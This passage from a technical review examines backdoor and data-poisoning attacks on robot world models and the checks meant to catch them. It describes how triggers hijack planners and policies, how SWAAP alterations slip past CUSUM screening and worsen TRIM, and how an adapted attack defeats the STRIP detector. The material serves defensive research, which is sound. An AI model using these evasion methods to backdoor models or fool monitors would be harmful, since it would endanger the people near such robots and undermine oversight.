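In another Reacher test, the researchers showed the trigger only from step 100 to step 199 of each episode. Averaged over 30 episodes, the cosine similarity with the target action was 0.02 before the trigger appeared, 0.88 while it was visible and 0.06 afterwards. The arm then returned to its original goal and completed the task every time. Walker walk showed the same pattern. However, nothing in these simulations could be permanently damaged. A real arm that moved the wrong way for a hundred steps might cause damage that prevents it from completing the task.

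*TrojanWorld* makes the effect last longer by also rewarding the target action during training in the steps after the trigger disappears. On one DreamerV3 task, in which a simulated finger spins an object, the trigger was visible for only 16% of the episode, but the robot kept moving in the target direction until the end. Without this extra training, the average distance from the target action after the trigger disappeared rose from 0.008 to 0.80.

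How long a backdoor's effect lasts also depends on the controller's memory, and a short memory makes a controller safer only if the trigger goes away. DreamerV3 carries information from earlier images forward at each step, whereas TD-MPC2 plans from a short context and mostly recovered once the trigger had left that context. On the same finger task, a brief trigger in the middle of the episode reduced TD-MPC2's return by 18%, but a trigger that stayed in view throughout reduced it by 99.8%.

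### Removing one part at a time

Riaño and colleagues repeated the attacks with one part of the training objective removed. The table's last column counts triggered steps with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

| Victim and missing part | Score without trigger | Score with trigger | Steps close to the target action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner on Reacher, nothing missing | 78% | 10.6% | 95% |
| Planner, no training on the outcome of the search | 76% | 4% | 0% |
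| Planner, target action does not keep the robot at the anchor | 56% | 8% | 36% |
| Planner, encoder not trained to map the trigger to the anchor | 82% | 0% | 65% |
| Policy on Walker walk, nothing missing | 961 | 42 | 100% |
| Policy, encoder not trained to map the trigger to the anchor | 952 | 942 | 0% |
| Policy, target action does not keep the robot at the anchor | 943 | 41 | 0% |
| Policy, no trap | 743 | 52 | 0% |
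| Policy, trap easier to leave | 946 | 50 | 77% |

The second row confirms that mapping the trigger to a latent state does not let the attacker choose the planner's action. Yet the arm still failed in 96% of triggered episodes, slightly more often than under the full attack. Likewise, in the policy results without the trap, the actor never came close to the target action, but its return still collapsed to 52. Disabling a robot therefore takes far fewer parts of the attack than steering it, which takes nearly all of them. The evidence is stronger on Walker walk, because on Reacher the patch also disrupted clean models.

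The encoder matters more in the policy attack than in the planner attack because a trained actor no longer uses the model's predictions. It uses only the encoded camera image from the downloaded model, so the trigger has no effect unless the encoder reacts to it. A planner keeps using the transition model, which can learn to react to a conspicuous patch without the encoder's help. With a fainter noise trigger, the transition model alone was not enough, and only 12% of steps came close to the target action.

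Removing the trap also lowered the policy's normal return from 961 to 743. Riaño and colleagues explain that without the trap, nothing makes the target action look better than the others. That accounts for the loss of control but not for why the policy walks worse when no trigger is present. The paper gives no margins of error for these tests, so the drop could be partly due to chance.

### Triggers that the encoder can see

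On Reacher, the backdoor worked about as well when the trigger patch was replaced with a change in the arm's colour, a blue tint over the whole image or noise across it. The cosine similarity was at least 0.95 in each case, and normal success stayed between 74% and 81%.

With noise four times weaker, the robot still followed the attacker (0.91), but average success without the trigger fell to 45%, with a standard deviation of 40 points across runs. The wide spread suggests that some backdoored models worked normally while others barely worked. At that strength, the encoder can't reliably separate triggered images from clean ones, so ordinary scenes may end up at the anchor too. An attacker who wants a trigger that people can't see therefore risks releasing a model that fails ordinary tests.

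All these triggers are digital changes to the simulator's images. To activate one on a real robot, an attacker would need access to the camera feed or an object that changes the image in much the same way under different lighting and from different angles. Riaño and colleagues did not test either approach.

The attack in *TrojanWorld* is triggered by a magenta sphere, and it worked less well when the sphere was moved. With the sphere in its training position, the attack ruined every drawer-opening episode that would otherwise have succeeded. Moving the sphere 2 cm lowered the share of such episodes ruined to 67% or 80% in three of the four directions tried. These figures are rough because each position had only ten episodes, but they give some idea of how precisely an attacker might have to place a real object.

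### Guessing the victim's controller

An attacker who publishes a checkpoint also has to guess whether people will use it with a planner or a policy. The planner attack and the policy attack have different training objectives, and Riaño and colleagues tested them on different world models. They did not test whether a checkpoint prepared for one kind of controller would also hijack the other.

The attack was less sensitive to changes within one kind of controller. On Reacher, the researchers kept the same backdoored model and varied the number of candidate plans, the number kept after each round and the number of rounds. In every setting, at least 81% of triggered steps stayed close to the target action. The lowest figure came from the longest search, 50 rounds, which suggests that more searching weakens the attack slightly. All these planners used the cross-entropy method, so the test does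 not cover planners that search in another way.

The small size of the models is another limitation. LeWorldModel has 15 million parameters, and Maes and colleagues report that it trains on a single graphics processor in a few hours, so a developer who distrusted a checkpoint of that size could train a new one. The threat is more serious for models that few people can afford to train, but neither Riaño and colleagues nor *TrojanWorld* tested an attack on one. *TrojanWorld* cites the cost of training and testing as the reason.

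## What checks on data and models detect

A team that uses world models can check for poisoning when new recordings arrive, when a model generates videos, when someone downloads a checkpoint, and while the robot is operating. Researchers have tested checks at each point, but only in small experiments with simulated robots. The checks caught some crude attacks but missed most attacks designed to look normal.

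### Screening new recordings

Residual screening compares each recorded transition with the prediction of a reference model, a world model that the developer already trusts. The developer reviews or discards any record whose residual, the difference between the recording and the prediction, is above a threshold. Setting the threshold requires clean recordings. The check misses false records that are close to the reference model's prediction. It can also flag accurate records of something new, such as a slippery floor, which the developer wants the model being trained to learn from.

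A threshold for single records ignores a run of residuals that are all slightly too large. CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", adds them up along a trajectory:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - m - \kappa)$$

Here $x_t$ is the residual at step $t$, $m$ is the median residual in clean recordings, and $\kappa$ is an allowance for normal variation. The total $S_t$ starts at zero and cannot fall below it. A trajectory's score is the highest value of $S_t$ along it.

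Suppose the median residual for a cup's position is 1 cm and the allowance is 0.5 cm. Three residuals of 1.9 cm in a row raise the total to 0.4, 0.8 and then 1.2 cm, so CUSUM can raise an alarm even if the limit for a single residual is 2 cm. But if an ordinary residual of 1 cm follows each large one, the total falls back to zero. CUSUM is therefore much weaker against altered records scattered among clean ones.

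Hu and colleagues tested CUSUM on data altered by SWAAP, their attack on fine-tuning data. They set the alarm threshold so that about 5% of clean trajectories should exceed it, and varied how strongly the attack penalised conspicuous changes. The AUC in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned trajectory scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than chance.

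| Task and version of the attack | AUC | Poisoned trajectories flagged | Clean trajectories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World push, aggressive | 0.864 | 20 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| Meta-World push, intermediate | 0.550 | 4 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| Meta-World push, stealthy | 0.509 | 4 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| Humanoid-walk, aggressive | 0.665 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Humanoid-walk, stealthy | 0.520 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

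The detector missed 30 of the 50 poisoned trajectories on push, even against the aggressive version. It did no better than chance against the stealthy version, which the main experiments used. The humanoid-walk result is less certain, because one detection in ten is compatible with a true detection rate above 40%.

The stealthy version passes because SWAAP makes each alteration about as large as the reference model's normal error on the same record. On push, altering a tenth of the records raised the dataset's average residual, measured relative to the size of the predicted state, only from 0.0799 to 0.0805. That is an average rise of about 0.006 per altered record, or 8% of the normal residual. Clean residuals vary far more. On humanoid-walk, their standard deviation was about half their mean. A threshold low enough to catch the altered records would therefore also flag a large share of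 the clean ones.

The detector used the developer's existing model as its reference, and the attacker had tuned the alterations to that same model's errors. A real attacker might not have this advantage. A separately trained reference model would make different errors, so some altered records might stand out against it. Hu and colleagues do not report trying this.

They also do not report checking the direction of the residuals. SWAAP's alterations have to push training in a consistent direction, whereas normal errors partly cancel out. A developer could calculate how a new batch of data would change the model's weights and compare this with the change from trusted data. But unaltered recordings of a new situation would also push the model in a consistent direction.

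Hu and colleagues plotted the 500 altered latent next states from humanoid-walk, each a vector of 512 numbers, along the two directions in which the data varied most (principal component analysis). The altered states largely overlapped with the originals. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't prove the two are indistinguishable, because an anomaly could lie in any of the other 510 directions. The plot also leaves out the actions that led to each state, so it can't show when an ordinary state is the wrong outcome, such as a cup still standing on a table after the arm has pushed it off.

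Combining simple checks may work better than refining one of them. Comparing neighbouring records exposes the basic version of SWAAP. The consistent version passes this comparison but may be easier to detect by its residuals. When it altered only 5% of the humanoid-walk transitions, the average residual was 0.102. In the main experiment, the average was 0.090 both for clean data and for data with 10% of the transitions altered by the basic version. These figures come from separate runs, so differences between the datasets may explain part of the gap. Hu and colleagues do not report a CUSUM test on the consistent version.

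### Checking generated videos

A developer who generates synthetic demonstrations can filter the videos before training a policy on them. Cosmos-Predict2.5, the video model in the visual prompt hijacking experiments, comes with guardrail models for this purpose. When Rathbun and colleagues switched them on and directly asked the video model for dangerous tasks, the guardrails did not flag even "pick up the handgun".

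The researchers then ran all their altered images through the model with the guardrails on. The guardrails neither detected the attack nor blocked the dangerous videos, including some with visible damage or objects that appeared from nowhere. Rathbun and colleagues believe the guardrails are mainly meant to stop nonsensical videos, not dangerous robot behaviour. That would explain why the handgun wasn't blocked, but such a filter should still catch objects that appear from nowhere. The researchers call these results preliminary and give no counts.

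A filter that checks only the instruction cannot stop visual prompt hijacking, because the developer's instruction is safe. The check must also cover what the robot does in the video. Rathbun and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model that can describe and label videos, for this purpose. They generated ten videos for each of nine dangerous objects and confirmed that the arm picked up the dangerous object in every video before giving them to the model.

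| Scene | Videos labelled correctly, by object | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Stove | Oil 10, cardboard 10, cereal box 9 | 29 of 30 |
| Gift box | Dynamite 8, gun 7, bomb 6 | 21 of 30 |
| Microwave | Cheese grater 5, knife 4, fork 1 | 10 of 30 |

The microwave scene may be hardest because its dangerous objects often turn into food partway through a hijacked video, which can mislead a labeller. Small object size may also contribute, since results were worst for the fork. Rathbun and colleagues do not say whether the ten videos for each object came from attacks or from direct instructions, so it is unclear how many of the failures were due to objects changing identity. A program that tracked each object from the first frame, which still shows the recorded scene, might do better, but they do not report testing one.

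Every video in the test was dangerous, so Qwen3-VL's perfect scores for oil and cardboard do not show that it can tell dangerous videos from safe ones. A labeller that gave the same answer every time could also have scored 100%. A usable filter also needs a low false-alarm rate. If 100 of 10,000 generated videos were dangerous, a filter that caught 67% of them, Qwen3-VL's overall rate, would leave 33 in the training data. A false-alarm rate of 5% would also discard 495 safe videos. It is unknown whether 33 dangerous videos would be enough to corrupt a policy, but three poisoned episodes were enough in the smolVLA experiment.

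With an action-conditioned model, a developer could also simulate several actions from each starting image before training a policy, and remove the images from which most predictions degrade badly. In Rathbun and colleagues' DINO-WM example, predictions degraded badly for every action far enough from the attacker's target, so this kind of attack should leave a visible pattern. They do not report testing such a filter or its effect on images that are merely unfamiliar.

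### Testing a downloaded checkpoint

Someone who downloads a world model can't inspect its training data, but can test how well it predicts their own clean recordings. Riaño and colleagues ran the usual tests on four backdoored checkpoints and seven clean ones that they had trained independently. Reconstruction error measures the difference between the decoded image and the original. Latent divergence measures the difference between the state the model predicts before a new image arrives and the state it infers afterwards. The table gives medians, with the range of the middle half of the models in brackets. Lower values are better throughout.

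| Test on clean recordings | Backdoored models | Clean models |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error (thousandths) | 1.026 (0.896–1.789) | 0.865 (0.764–0.945) |
| One-step prediction error (thousandths) | 2.258 (1.963–3.644) | 2.010 (1.781–2.166) |
| Latent divergence | 19.36 (17.31–25.15) | 17.24 (15.76–18.28) |

One of the four backdoored checkpoints stood out clearly, but the other three fell within the normal variation of clean models on every measure. As a group, the backdoored models did somewhat worse on all three tests, with medians 12–19% higher, but a user normally has only one checkpoint to judge.

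The user also needs to know what test results are normal for a clean model. Riaño and colleagues could judge the checkpoints because they had seven clean models for comparison. Someone who downloads a model is unlikely to have such a set, since anyone able to train one would have little need to download a model. An attacker can also run the same tests before publishing and discard any checkpoint that stands out.

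Planners depend on longer predictions, so errors over several steps are a more sensitive test for them. Over seven steps, the backdoored model's predictions drifted from the true latent states slightly more than a clean model's did. Without a matching clean model for comparison, a user could not tell this difference from ordinary variation between training runs. The drift test stopped at seven steps, but longer tests might reveal more, since the backdoor was easier to notice when victims trained policies on 25-step rollouts.

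Performance on the user's own task was an equally inconsistent sign of the backdoor. The backdoor cut the normal return by about a quarter on quadruped walk but hardly changed it on walker walk or cheetah run.

None of these tests includes the trigger. Liu and colleagues describe a dormant phase in which a backdoor survives training and validation on clean data. Passing the tests therefore shows that a model works without the trigger, but gives almost no evidence of how it behaves when the trigger appears.

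A scanner can search for the trigger instead. Riaño and colleagues adapted one called DECREE, which looks for a small image change that makes the model map many different clean images to nearly the same latent state. When they gave the scanner the latent state the attacker had chosen (the anchor), it distinguished backdoored models from clean ones. The cosine similarity between the resulting states and the anchor was 0.51–0.89 for backdoored models and 0.03–0.20 for clean ones. A real user would not know the anchor, and without it the scanner's consistency score was 0.66–0.95 for backdoored models and 0.28–0.95 for clean ones, so no threshold could reliably pick out the backdoored models. Only clean models scored below 0.66, so a low score was mild evidence that a model was clean, but a high score gave little information either way.

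A user might be able to guess the anchor, however, because in the attack on policies it is a running average of latent states from clean recordings. A user with similar recordings could calculate their own average and give it to the scanner, though Riaño and colleagues do not report trying this. An attacker who expected this could choose a different anchor, but the attack would be less reliable if normal training rarely reached that state.

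### Comparing predictions with outcomes

While a robot is running, its software can measure how far each predicted next state deviates from the state that actually follows. This tests the model in the situations the robot actually encounters. The check requires a record of normal deviation, and it misses harmful errors no larger than the usual ones. Hu and colleagues measured the average deviation, relative to the size of the real next state, for the original models and for the models fine-tuned on SWAAP's data.

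| Simulated task | Deviation, original model | Deviation, poisoned model | Increase | Fall in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog-walk | 0.056 | 0.061 | 9% | 6% |
| Dog-run | 0.052 | 0.064 | 23% | 25% |
| Cheetah-run | 0.026 | 0.036 | 38% | 4% |
| Meta-World soccer | 0.033 | 0.064 | 94% | 14% |
| Meta-World push | 0.080 | 0.171 | 114% | 8% |
| ManiSkill2 lift-cube | 0.019 | 0.068 | 258% | 9% |

This deviation is the clearest signal that SWAAP leaves. On the push task it roughly doubled, far beyond the variation between runs. Across the twelve tasks, it rose by at least 75% on the seven that involve an arm or hand, but by only 9–38% on the five with walking or running bodies.

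The size of the increase in deviation is a poor guide to the damage, because errors matter to a planner if they change how it ranks its plans. On lift-cube the deviation more than tripled while the return fell by 9%, whereas on dog-run a much smaller increase came with the largest fall in return.

A rise in deviation also does not prove that someone attacked the data. Altering the push data towards a random target raised the deviation to 0.176, slightly more than SWAAP did. Hu and colleagues used the model before fine-tuning as their baseline and do not report the deviation after fine-tuning on clean data, so some of the increase might come from fine-tuning itself. A developer would still have good reason to investigate if the deviation doubled.

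By then the robot may already have done harm, so the paper calls monitoring a late-stage defence. Each figure in the table averages ten runs of about 5,000 transitions, and each run covers ten full episodes on dog-walk or fifty on push. A single episode can be misleading. In a separate humanoid-walk test, the deviation was 0.09 ± 0.05 for the clean model and 0.14 ± 0.08 for the poisoned one, so many episodes with the poisoned model would have looked normal.

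A developer could look for the same signal before putting the fine-tuned model on the robot, by testing it on trusted recordings. Hu and colleagues do not report this test, although it would take little work. The difference might be smaller than the one in the table, because a misled planner can steer the robot into states that older recordings do not contain.

Averages are even less useful against a backdoor, whose trigger may appear only once. Riaño and colleagues point out that a planner can compare its prediction with the next image only after taking the first affected action. LeWorldModel's planner carries out 25 simulated movements before it processes another image, so this comparison would come even later.

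The design of their backdoor suggests another problem, although they did not test it. As long as the robot takes the target action with the trigger in view, the predicted and observed latent states should both stay at the anchor, even though the real arm is moving. To detect this mismatch, a monitor would need data from outside the compromised encoder, such as the arm's joint angles. The latent states should disagree sharply when the trigger first appears, however, because the model predicted an ordinary scene. This disagreement could provide a warning before the first affected action, but a person walking into view might cause a similar jump.

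A policy trained on imagined rollouts makes no predictions when it runs, so the developer can compare predictions with real outcomes only by keeping the world model running alongside the policy. The comparison is impossible during training because an imagined rollout has no real outcome.

Using the same world model as a safety monitor increases the risk, because the monitor approves any dangerous action that the model wrongly predicts is safe. Liu and colleagues call this a "predictive safety illusion" and warn that people may trust such predictions too much, especially when they take the form of a convincing video.

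### When one side knows the other's method

Hu and colleagues describe the defences they tested as non-adaptive, meaning that nobody had redesigned the detectors to look for SWAAP. SWAAP's designers, however, had prepared for residual screening. The poor CUSUM results therefore do not rule out a better detector.

The tests on generated videos instead favoured the defender, because Rathbun and colleagues did not optimise their images to fool the guardrails or Qwen3-VL. Both failed anyway, and an attacker who tried to evade them would probably do even better.

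Riaño and colleagues tested both sides' adaptations with STRIP, a detector that looks for triggers while the robot runs. It blends the current camera image with each of eight clean images and compares the planner's actions for the blends. Blends of a clean scene should lead to different actions, whereas a strong trigger still works after blending and keeps producing the same action. STRIP separated images with a visible patch perfectly from clean ones (AUC 1.00), but did worse when the trigger was noise across the whole image (0.72), because blending weakened the noise. It also runs the planner nine times for every image, which the researchers consider impractical for real-time control.

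They then adapted the detector to their own attack. Because the backdoor sends every triggered image to the same latent state, the new version compares the latent states of the blends without running the planner. It needed much less computation and reached an AUC of 1.00 for both triggers. Finally, they adapted the attack by training the model to treat a blended image with the trigger as clean. The detector's AUC dropped to 0.49, no better than guessing, while the backdoor still hijacked 96% of the episodes in which the trigger appeared.

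## Defences during training, repair and operation

Defences against poisoned world models have had little success in the few published tests. Hu and colleagues tried a method that discards suspicious training records, but their attack, SWAAP, did more damage when this defence was used. Riaño and colleagues tried to repair backdoored checkpoints, but only a treatment strong enough to harm normal performance removed the trigger's effect. Both groups ran their tests in simulation. The defences marked as proposals below come from other areas of robotics and security, and neither group tested them on a poisoned world model.

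| Defence | Entry point it protects | Main cost | Evidence on poisoned world models |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIM, which discards poorly predicted records | Fine-tuning data | Some of the genuine data | Tested, and the attack did more damage |
| Adversarial training | Images fed to an honest model | Several times more computation | Proposal |
| Fine-tuning or pruning with clean data | Downloaded checkpoint | Normal performance, if the repair is strong | Tested, with little success |
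| Trigger detector with a safe stop | Downloaded checkpoint | False stops | Detector tested, safe stop not tested |
| Comparison of independently trained models | One bad dataset or checkpoint among several | Training and running every model | Proposal |
| Safety filter with its own sensors | All three, for hazards the sensors can measure | Extra sensors and interrupted tasks | Proposal |
| Provenance records, signatures and separate custody | Files that someone alters after they leave their source | Storage and management of keys | Proposal |

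### Discarding the records that fit worst

During fine-tuning, TRIM repeatedly ranks the recorded transitions by their residuals, discards those with the largest and updates the model on the rest. Like residual screening, it relies on false outcomes fitting the model's predictions badly. Hu and colleagues set TRIM to discard 20% of the transitions and tested it on humanoid-walk, where the clean model achieved a return of 866. The table also shows TRIM's effect on the simpler attack that copies the target model's predictions into the records.

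| Attack on the fine-tuning data | Return without TRIM | Return with TRIM |
|---|---|---|
| SWAAP | 521 ± 332 | 183 ± 356 |
| Copied predictions | 727 ± 205 | 599 ± 297 |

Hu and colleagues conjecture that SWAAP's altered records cause TRIM to remove clean records. This is plausible because SWAAP gives each altered record a residual of ordinary size.

However, a higher share of poisoned data can't be the whole explanation. The attacker had altered 10% of the transitions. Even if TRIM discarded only clean ones, the altered share would rise to just 12.5%, and without TRIM the return was still 317 when the attacker altered 20%. Which clean transitions TRIM removes probably matters too. With a squared-error loss, transitions with larger residuals have more influence on the model's weights, so TRIM discards the clean transitions that would correct the model most.

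Suppose a model predicts that a cup slides 10 cm. Of ten new recordings, seven show 10 cm, two made on a wet patch show 13 cm, and one shows 9 cm because an attacker changed it from 10 cm. Training on all ten gives an average prediction of 10.5 cm. TRIM discards the two genuine recordings from the wet patch and keeps the altered one, so the prediction falls to 9.9 cm.

The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain because returns varied greatly between episodes and the paper's text gives no return for TRIM on clean data. Discarding a fifth of the data might lower the return even without an attack. TRIM may still help against cruder alterations that produce large residuals, but, like residual screening, it also rejects accurate recordings of new situations.

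### Training on altered images

Adversarial training exposes a model to altered inputs while it is still learning. For each training image, a search finds the small change that most disturbs the prediction, and training then teaches the model to predict the correct outcome anyway. For a world model with encoder $e$ and transition model $f$, one version of the objective is

$$\min_{e,f}\; \max_{\|d\| \le c}\; \| f(e(x+d), a) - z' \|^2$$

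Here $x$ is the image, $d$ the change to its pixels, $c$ the largest change allowed, $a$ the action and $z'$ the latent state of the recorded next image. The inner search looks for the pixel change an attacker would use, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training. A developer can also train the encoder alone by requiring $e(x+d)$ to stay close to $e(x)$.

This targets the weakness that visual prompt hijacking and visual transition hijacking exploit, which is that small pixel changes have large effects on predictions. It doesn't help when the recorded outcome is false, because the model then learns to predict the false outcome reliably. It also doesn't cover a conspicuous trigger patch, because the search considers only small changes.

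If the inner search takes ten steps and computes a gradient at each one, training needs roughly eleven times as much computation as it would without the search. Few robot developers could afford that for a model the size of Cosmos-Predict2.5.

The limit on pixel changes does not cover the choice of scene, which a data supplier also controls. Adversarial training on familiar views might therefore leave the model vulnerable from the new camera angles where visual prompt hijacking worked best. The ARB4WM benchmark, which runs white-box attacks on Dreamer-style agents, could measure whether such training makes an agent harder to disturb at run time. Its attacks do not plant backdoors, so a good score would not be evidence that a dataset or checkpoint is safe.

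RAMBO-RL, which trains a policy against a deliberately pessimistic world model, should help with gaps in the data. But it treats recorded transitions as accurate, including any that an attacker has altered.

### Repairing a downloaded checkpoint

Riaño and colleagues tested four repairs that need only clean recordings. They left out methods that require examples of the trigger or a matching clean model, because a victim would have neither.

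- Clean fine-tuning continues the model's training on clean recordings.
- Fine-pruning switches off the hidden units that are least active on clean recordings, since a backdoor may use them, and then fine-tunes the model.
- Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) looks for units where a small disturbance greatly increases the error on clean data, and switches those off.
- Neural attention distillation (NAD) briefly fine-tunes a copy of the model, then trains the original to match the copy's internal activity as well as the clean data.

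The repairs were first applied to the planner's world model on Reacher, the arm-reaching task. The last column counts the triggered steps in which the action's cosine similarity to the attacker's target was above 0.8.

| Repair | Success without the trigger | Success with the trigger | Steps close to the target action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 10.6% | 95% |
| Clean fine-tuning | 81% | 8% | 39% |
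| Fine-pruning, 10% of units | 82% | 7% | 39% |
| ANP, 10% of units | 80% | 3% | 86% |
| ANP, 20% of units | 77% | 5% | 62% |
| ANP, 80% of units | 32% | 16% | 23% |
| NAD | 67% | 5% | 27% |

Most repairs weakened the attacker's control over the arm's direction, but the arm still failed in at least 84% of triggered episodes. The patch also disrupts clean models on this task, so even a perfect repair might raise triggered success to only about 52%, and no repair came close to that.

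Riaño and colleagues emphasise that more than a quarter of triggered steps still followed the attacker after every repair that involved fine-tuning. This overstates the attack's remaining effect after NAD. Reacher has only two action dimensions, and about 20% of randomly chosen directions would pass the same threshold, so the 27% measured after NAD may be little above chance.

The attack on policies was harder to weaken. After each repair, the researchers trained a new policy inside the world model on Walker walk. Clean fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD all preserved a normal return of about 950, but the policy still took the target action at every triggered step. Removing 20% of the units with ANP left a normal return of 920 and stopped the attacker from choosing the robot's movement, but the attacker could still make the robot fail, with a triggered return of only 22.

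The researchers then fine-tuned the model with a higher learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. They did the same with a clean model for comparison. Each cell shows the return without the trigger, then with it.

| Clean data | Learning rate, relative to the lowest | Backdoored model | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full set | 1 | 952, 17 | 957, 955 |
| Full set | 10 | 811, 65 | 863, 846 |
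| Full set | 30 | 648, 670 | 156, 121 |
| Smaller set | 1 | 964, 49 | 957, 954 |
| Smaller set | 10 | 959, 120 | 890, 865 |
| Smaller set | 30 | 52, 59 | 51, 43 |

The trigger lost its effect only at the highest learning rate. At that rate, the repaired model's normal return was about a third lower than before with the full set of clean data, and the policy could barely walk with the smaller set.

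The treatment also cut the clean model's return to 156, which matters because a user who can't tell whether a checkpoint has a backdoor would have to treat clean ones too. It is unclear why the backdoored model did so much better, at 648. The paper reports no margins of error for these returns, so differences between training runs may partly explain the gap.

Clean recordings never contain the trigger, so fine-tuning on them does not directly correct the model's response to it. Moderate fine-tuning can therefore leave that response in place, while aggressive fine-tuning removes it along with much of what the model has learned. Riaño and colleagues add that these repairs were designed for classifiers, whose backdoors often sit in a small group of units. In a world model, the planner's search or the policy's training also amplifies any backdoor that remains.

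A developer could paste random patches onto clean images and train the encoder to ignore them. This might weaken a patch trigger even if the developer doesn't know what the trigger looks like, but it may not help against a change in the arm's colour. Riaño and colleagues do not report trying this defence. Repairs are hard to compare across studies because, according to Liu and colleagues, researchers have no reusable collection of backdoored checkpoints to test them on.

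### What the robot does after an alarm

If a backdoor can't be removed, a detector can still look for its trigger while the robot operates. The adapted STRIP detector, which blends each camera image with clean ones, detected the original triggers until the researchers changed the attack to evade it. Even a perfect detector would not be enough, because a robot's controller has to issue a command at every step and can't simply reject an input as an image classifier can. Riaño and colleagues therefore conclude that the robot needs a safe fallback until new observations arrive, but they did not test one.

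The fallback has to work without the suspect model, because planning again with the same world model or passing the image through the same encoder would reintroduce the fault. Liu and colleagues list several responses to high predicted risk or unreliable uncertainty estimates, including slowing down, stopping, collecting more sensor data and handing control to a person.

Stopping is usually safe for a robot arm above a table, but a humanoid that freezes in mid-stride may fall over, and a car that stops in a fast lane creates a new danger. For the simulated walking robot, stopping would mean holding one pose, which is much the same as what the attack makes it do.

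False alarms are another problem. A robot that processes ten images per second handles 36,000 in an hour, so if the detector wrongly flags one clean image in a thousand, the robot will stop 36 times an hour. Waiting for several flagged images in a row before stopping would reduce false alarms, but LeWorldModel's planner could carry out dozens of movements in the meantime.

A fallback also lets anyone who knows the trigger use it to stop the robot. This is usually less dangerous than letting an attacker choose the robot's movement, but the robot may remain stopped until somebody removes the trigger or switches to a controller that does not use the checkpoint.

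### Disagreement between independently trained models

Liu and colleagues recommend using an ensemble, a group of models trained for the same purpose, to reduce confident but false predictions. If the models' predictions differ widely, the robot can reject the plan or choose a more cautious one.

In the earlier example of the arm carrying a cup, the true gap to the person was 8 cm and the faulty model predicted 11 cm. If two unpoisoned models also made predictions and both predicted 8 cm, the median would be 8 cm, so the penalty would apply and the planner would choose the detour.

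The models in an ensemble have to be independent in their training data and in any checkpoint they start from. Three models trained on the same poisoned recordings, with different random starting weights, could all learn to predict 11 cm, and their agreement would make the false prediction look more trustworthy. Copies fine-tuned from one backdoored checkpoint could also share its backdoor, as the repair tests suggest. Ensembles are better suited to detecting gaps in the data, where the models' predictions are less constrained and more likely to differ.

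A developer could limit any one supplier's influence by training each model on recordings from a different supplier. Each model would then have less training data, with more gaps in it, so the models would disagree more often in harmless situations too. Planning with three models also takes about three times as much computation as planning with one.

Independently trained encoders produce latent vectors that don't correspond to each other, so the developer would have to compare the models' predictions of physical quantities, such as the gap. An attacker might design poisoned data to affect several models at once.

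### Safety filters that do not use the world model

A safety filter sits between the controller and the motors and blocks or changes unsafe commands. It can work from measured distances and known physics, without any learned prediction. One common design, the control barrier function, restricts movement more tightly as the robot approaches a limit. In a simple form, the rule is

$$v \le k\,(d - d_{\min})$$

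where $v$ is the arm's speed towards the person, $d$ the measured distance between them, $d_{\min}$ the smallest distance allowed, and $k$ a constant that sets how early the arm slows down.

With a minimum distance of 10 cm and $k = 2$ per second, the arm may approach at 40 cm per second from 30 cm away, but at only 10 cm per second from 15 cm away. At 10 cm it has to stop approaching. The filter doesn't use the world model's false prediction of an 11 cm gap, so it stops the arm before it gets too close, even if the planner still chooses the direct path. A real filter also has to allow for sensor delay and braking distance.

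This kind of filter could limit the damage from all three entry points, because it does not depend on how the fault got into the model. But it only covers hazards that its sensors can measure. A distance sensor can't tell a metal cheese grater from a steak, so the filter would not stop an arm from putting the grater on a plate bound for the microwave.

Liu and colleagues recommend checking the whole planned trajectory, because a series of safe steps can still lead to an unsafe one. For a short movement, the arm's known geometry and braking limits may be enough for this check. However, the filter is cautious, so it may block safe paths or leave the arm stuck halfway through a task.

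The filter's sensors also have to be separate from the world model's. If the filter estimates distance from the same camera image, one altered object could mislead both. Attackers can still fool separate sensors by feeding false signals to lidar and satellite navigation. Liu and colleagues suggest cross-checking several sensors against each other and against known physics. For instance, a car could slow down if its wheels, motion sensors and satellite receiver gave incompatible speeds.

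### When the safety checker is also a world model

Simple physical rules can't anticipate everything, such as whether a stack of plates will topple. Developers therefore also use learned world models as safety checkers, which simulate a proposed action and approve it if the predicted result looks safe. Such a checker can consider more complicated futures than a distance rule, but more can go wrong with it. Liu and colleagues describe four ways to subvert one:

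- An altered camera image gives the checker a false starting state.
- A poisoned transition model predicts the wrong result from the correct state.
- An injected instruction changes the rules that the checker applies.
- Poor uncertainty estimates make the checker confident in a situation it has never encountered.

They illustrate the first with a hypothetical mobile robot near a glass door. An attacker's sticker corrupts the image, the checker, which nobody has tampered with, predicts no obstacle for three seconds, and the robot drives into the door.

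If the planner and the checker use the same world model, the check adds almost no protection. Suppose a model wrongly predicts that 2% of dangerous actions are safe. An independent checker with the same error rate would miss 2% of those, so only 0.04% of dangerous actions would pass both. If the checker used the same model, the full 2% would pass. In practice the result would be worse, because the planner's search tends to find the model's errors.

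A second world model helps only to the extent that its data, weights and sensors are separate from those of the first. *Attacking the Trusted Imagination* found that the link between imagined futures and actions varies widely between systems, so even an accurate predicted future may not reveal what the robot will do.

Liu and colleagues propose measuring how often a checker approves actions that turn out to be unsafe. This requires a log of the predicted risk, the checker's decision and the real outcome for each action, and they say no public benchmark provides all three. Task success alone would not reveal these mistaken approvals, since a robot can finish its job and still pass too close to someone.

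### Provenance, signatures and separate custody

Provenance records show where data came from and how they were changed. For a recording, they could include the robot, the operator, the time and every later edit. For a synthetic video, they should include the starting image, the instruction and the version of the world model that generated it. The records do not detect attacks, but if a developer later discovers that a supplier's images were altered, the developer can use them to trace the videos made from those images and the policies trained on those videos, then withdraw the affected material.

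Digital signatures let the developer detect later changes to the files and their records. The supplier's software calculates a short fingerprint of each file and signs the fingerprint with a secret key. The developer's software recalculates the fingerprint and checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if even one pixel or weight has changed since the file was signed.

A valid signature shows who supplied a file and that it has not changed since it was signed, but not that the file is harmless. The data supplier in the attacks by Rathbun and colleagues could sign the altered images, and the publisher of a backdoored checkpoint could sign its weights. Signing would still make it harder for a third party to replace a clean checkpoint with a malicious one.

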